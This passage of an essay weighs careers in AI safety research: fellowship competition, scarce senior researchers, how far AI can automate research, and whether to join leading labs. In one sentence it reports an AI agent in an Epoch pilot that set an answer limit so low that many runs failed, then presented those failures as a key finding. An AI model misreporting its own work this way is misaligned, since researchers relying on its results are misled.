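The advantage is far smaller than it was in the early days, though much of it remains. A difference in solvability could cancel a 25-fold advantage, so someone who relies on crowding now has to defend her view of k as well. She can argue that k has risen, because researchers can now experiment on powerful AI systems that didn't exist in 2007. The field also has funders, training programmes and experienced people, so a newcomer no longer has to do most of the set-up work that made the emptiest fields unattractive.

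The more people work on making AI more capable, the less time safety researchers have to find a solution before AI becomes dangerous. Whether this makes an extra year of safety work more or less valuable depends on whether it brings the arrival of the solution and the danger closer together or moves them further apart. The 519,000 people could also move into safety quickly if companies or governments decided to pay for it.

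### Who would have taken the place?

Research fellowships are the usual way into the field. Many of them accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, yet between 2,000 and 2,500 people should complete one in 2026. That is about twice as many as worked in the whole field in 2025, on the narrower count. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, reports that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. The other programmes can't all match that rate unless the field is growing much faster than 25 per cent a year or the narrower count is far too low. Some people may also complete more than one fellowship.

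An applicant who wins one of these places probably displaces somebody nearly as good. Suppose the selectors' scores correlate at 0.5 with how well people later do the work, which is respectable for a hiring process. If 3 per cent get in, the average successful applicant will do better than the person who just missed by about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the gap between an average person and someone better than 58 people out of 100. The gap would be wider if a few exceptional researchers produce most of the results and the selectors can recognise them.

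This calculation assumes that the programme fills every place, but many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. An applicant who narrowly meets such a programme's standard displaces nobody. A low acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that successful applicants are replaceable. Applicants can ask a programme whether it filled all its places last year.

The shortage is at the next stage, because most new fellows are young and need supervision, and few experienced researchers are available to give it. Suppose one senior researcher can supervise five juniors, and juniors are already waiting for places. Another junior would add almost nothing, but another senior researcher would add her own work and that of the five juniors she supervises. Research managers are especially scarce, and they don't have to be outstanding researchers themselves.

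Organisations also struggle to find heads of operations who have run something before and care about the goal. One such hire may let a small institute take on several more researchers. Computer security specialists and people who understand both AI and government are also scarce. Openings for generalists can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's standard.

Grant-makers have so little time that they leave promising projects unfunded, and they may soon have more money to give away. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and Nolan reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. If many of them donate part of their new wealth, money will become less scarce relative to people, and a person who can spend it well will make more difference than before.

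Somebody who starts work that no one is doing displaces no other applicant, but others may be about to start it too. This was unlikely when only a handful of people knew about the problem. Public attention to the danger surged after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying he feared that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Several programmes now help people found AI safety organisations. An obvious project in 2026 will probably occur to someone else within a year or two, so its founder's counterfactual impact is mostly that the work starts sooner. A project that needs an unusual combination of knowledge may still wait much longer for someone else to start it.

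### Could the "someone else" be an AI system?

So far the runner-up has been another person, but it may now be an AI system. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model can complete half the time. In METR's original tests, the time horizon doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

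The models were much weaker at tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, a common job in AI safety. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

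In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models work from their research group, Epoch AI, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The two best models met 65 per cent of those standards. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a key finding about the tested models.

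The agent had done nearly everything a researcher does and then misread the result. A person who notices such an error in an afternoon may contribute more than the agent did in a week of experiments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later tested six models on Epoch's work, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and none met the standard for employees. But fewer tasks now need a person. Hong and colleagues had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

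The AI companies report something similar. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI wants an automated researcher by March 2028 and says such a system could also work on safety. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents were finishing 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

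Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures like these to argue that popular forecasts exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He finds that the tasks models can complete inside OpenAI at an 80 per cent success rate are 33 times shorter than extrapolations from METR's tests imply. If task length doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would close in only about 20 months, but Naam argues that progress on real tasks is slower, so the gap is widening. If he is right, people will remain necessary for much longer than a 20-month delay would imply.

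### Does AI labour make one researcher matter less?

One view is that if a company can run 10,000 automated safety researchers, one more human adds little. The opposite view is that machines can do almost everything except choose the right question and recognise a real result, so the few people who can do those things now direct far more work than before.

The logarithmic model shows the assumptions behind each answer. Suppose 1,100 people work on AI safety, and AI increases the amount of work tenfold in one of three ways.

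| What AI does | What one more person adds, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Makes every researcher ten times as fast | The same |
| Does the work of 9,900 researchers without any help | One tenth as much |
| Does everything except choose and check the work, which only 100 of the 1,100 people can do well | 11 times as much if she can do it too, otherwise nothing |

In the first row, the newcomer does ten times as much work as she would have before, but so does everyone else, and the extra work is worth a tenth as much because the easier problems are gone. So AI that only speeds people up doesn't change the argument. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports one such speed-up. Participants used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random, to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in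 eight. The study was a small pilot with a single task, and it didn't compare working with AI to working without it.

For now, the evidence from Epoch and METR fits the last row best. That is bad news for the typical fellowship applicant, whose main skill may be running experiments somebody else designed, and good news for experienced researchers, who were already in short supply. Nobody knows whether only one safety researcher in 11 can choose and check work well. If half of them can, a newcomer with that ability adds only twice as much as she would without AI.

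The situation could also change quickly. Someone who can already supervise research can contribute now, but someone who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 is betting that human judgement will still be scarce in 2031.

AI also speeds up the work that creates the danger. After studying this inside Anthropic, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the acceleration (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

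If AI sped up safety and capabilities research equally, the solution and the danger would both come sooner, in the same order. But developers can train models most easily on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and much of safety research has no such answers. Suppose that at the old pace, safety researchers would need 10 years to find a solution and dangerous systems were 12 years away. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities research but makes safety research only 1.5 times as fast, the dangerous systems arrive after 6 years and the solution after 6.7. Someone who finds a way to make safety research easier to check, so that machines can do more of it, could therefore make a large difference.

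### Is it better to work inside a leading laboratory?

Most of this AI labour belongs to a few companies. Udinmwen reports that some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Over 250 working days, that would come to $5.75 million, about ten times the Singularity Institute's budget in 2009. A safety researcher outside the companies rarely has access to nearly as much AI labour, and can't study models that the companies haven't released.

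An insider may also influence how a company uses its AI systems. Suppose those systems do as much research as 10,000 people. An employee who persuades her managers to move 1 per cent of that research to safety adds the equivalent of 100 researchers, or 9 per cent of the field in 2025. But few employees can do this alone, and several may be pressing for the same change. Outsiders may soon find it easier to tell whether such efforts succeed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its computing power, and proposes letting the public follow them.

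An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially, so that others compete to be careful too. If this works, an employee who helps Anthropic succeed also makes its rivals safer.

Critics say Anthropic is speeding up the danger it warns about. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". In *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), researchers told Huo that all the leading developers were too focused on racing while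 safety fell behind.

The race to the top also depends on rivals choosing to follow. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*, former Anthropic employee Shaya Zarkesh argued in a letter to former colleagues that the company's example may have little effect on companies that don't trust it or talk to it. To judge the claim, we would need to know which safety measures rivals copied and whether they would have adopted them anyway.

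A person's effect on AI safety depends heavily on the job, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 1,000 people at one company do the research that sets the pace for the whole industry. By the 1/N rule, one person's year of that work brings dangerous AI about nine hours closer, while one person's year of safety research in a field of 1,100 brings a solution about eight hours closer. In the deadline model, someone who takes a job making AI more capable, hoping to gain influence later, therefore does about as much harm as a safety researcher does good in the same time. The harm is smaller if another engineer would have done the job equally well, or if a rival company is only days behind.

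The argument is much stronger for a safety researcher at the same company, though her work may have side effects. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models better behaved, but it also made them much easier to sell. As in the case of George and the weapons laboratory, she has a reason to take the post if it would otherwise go to somebody who cares less about the danger.

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic pressing their employers to change. They probably have influence because they are hard to replace, which is true of few new recruits. One person also has less influence among 5,000 employees than among the first fifty.

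Coxon had his greatest known effect by resigning, which an outsider could not have done. It is unclear how much of the attention was due to him, because the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown at about the same time, and later resignations will surely get less coverage than the first. The option to resign is also useful only to someone who would take it. After a few years, shares, friends and interesting work will all make leaving harder, so a safety researcher who joins a leading company should decide beforehand what would make her resign.
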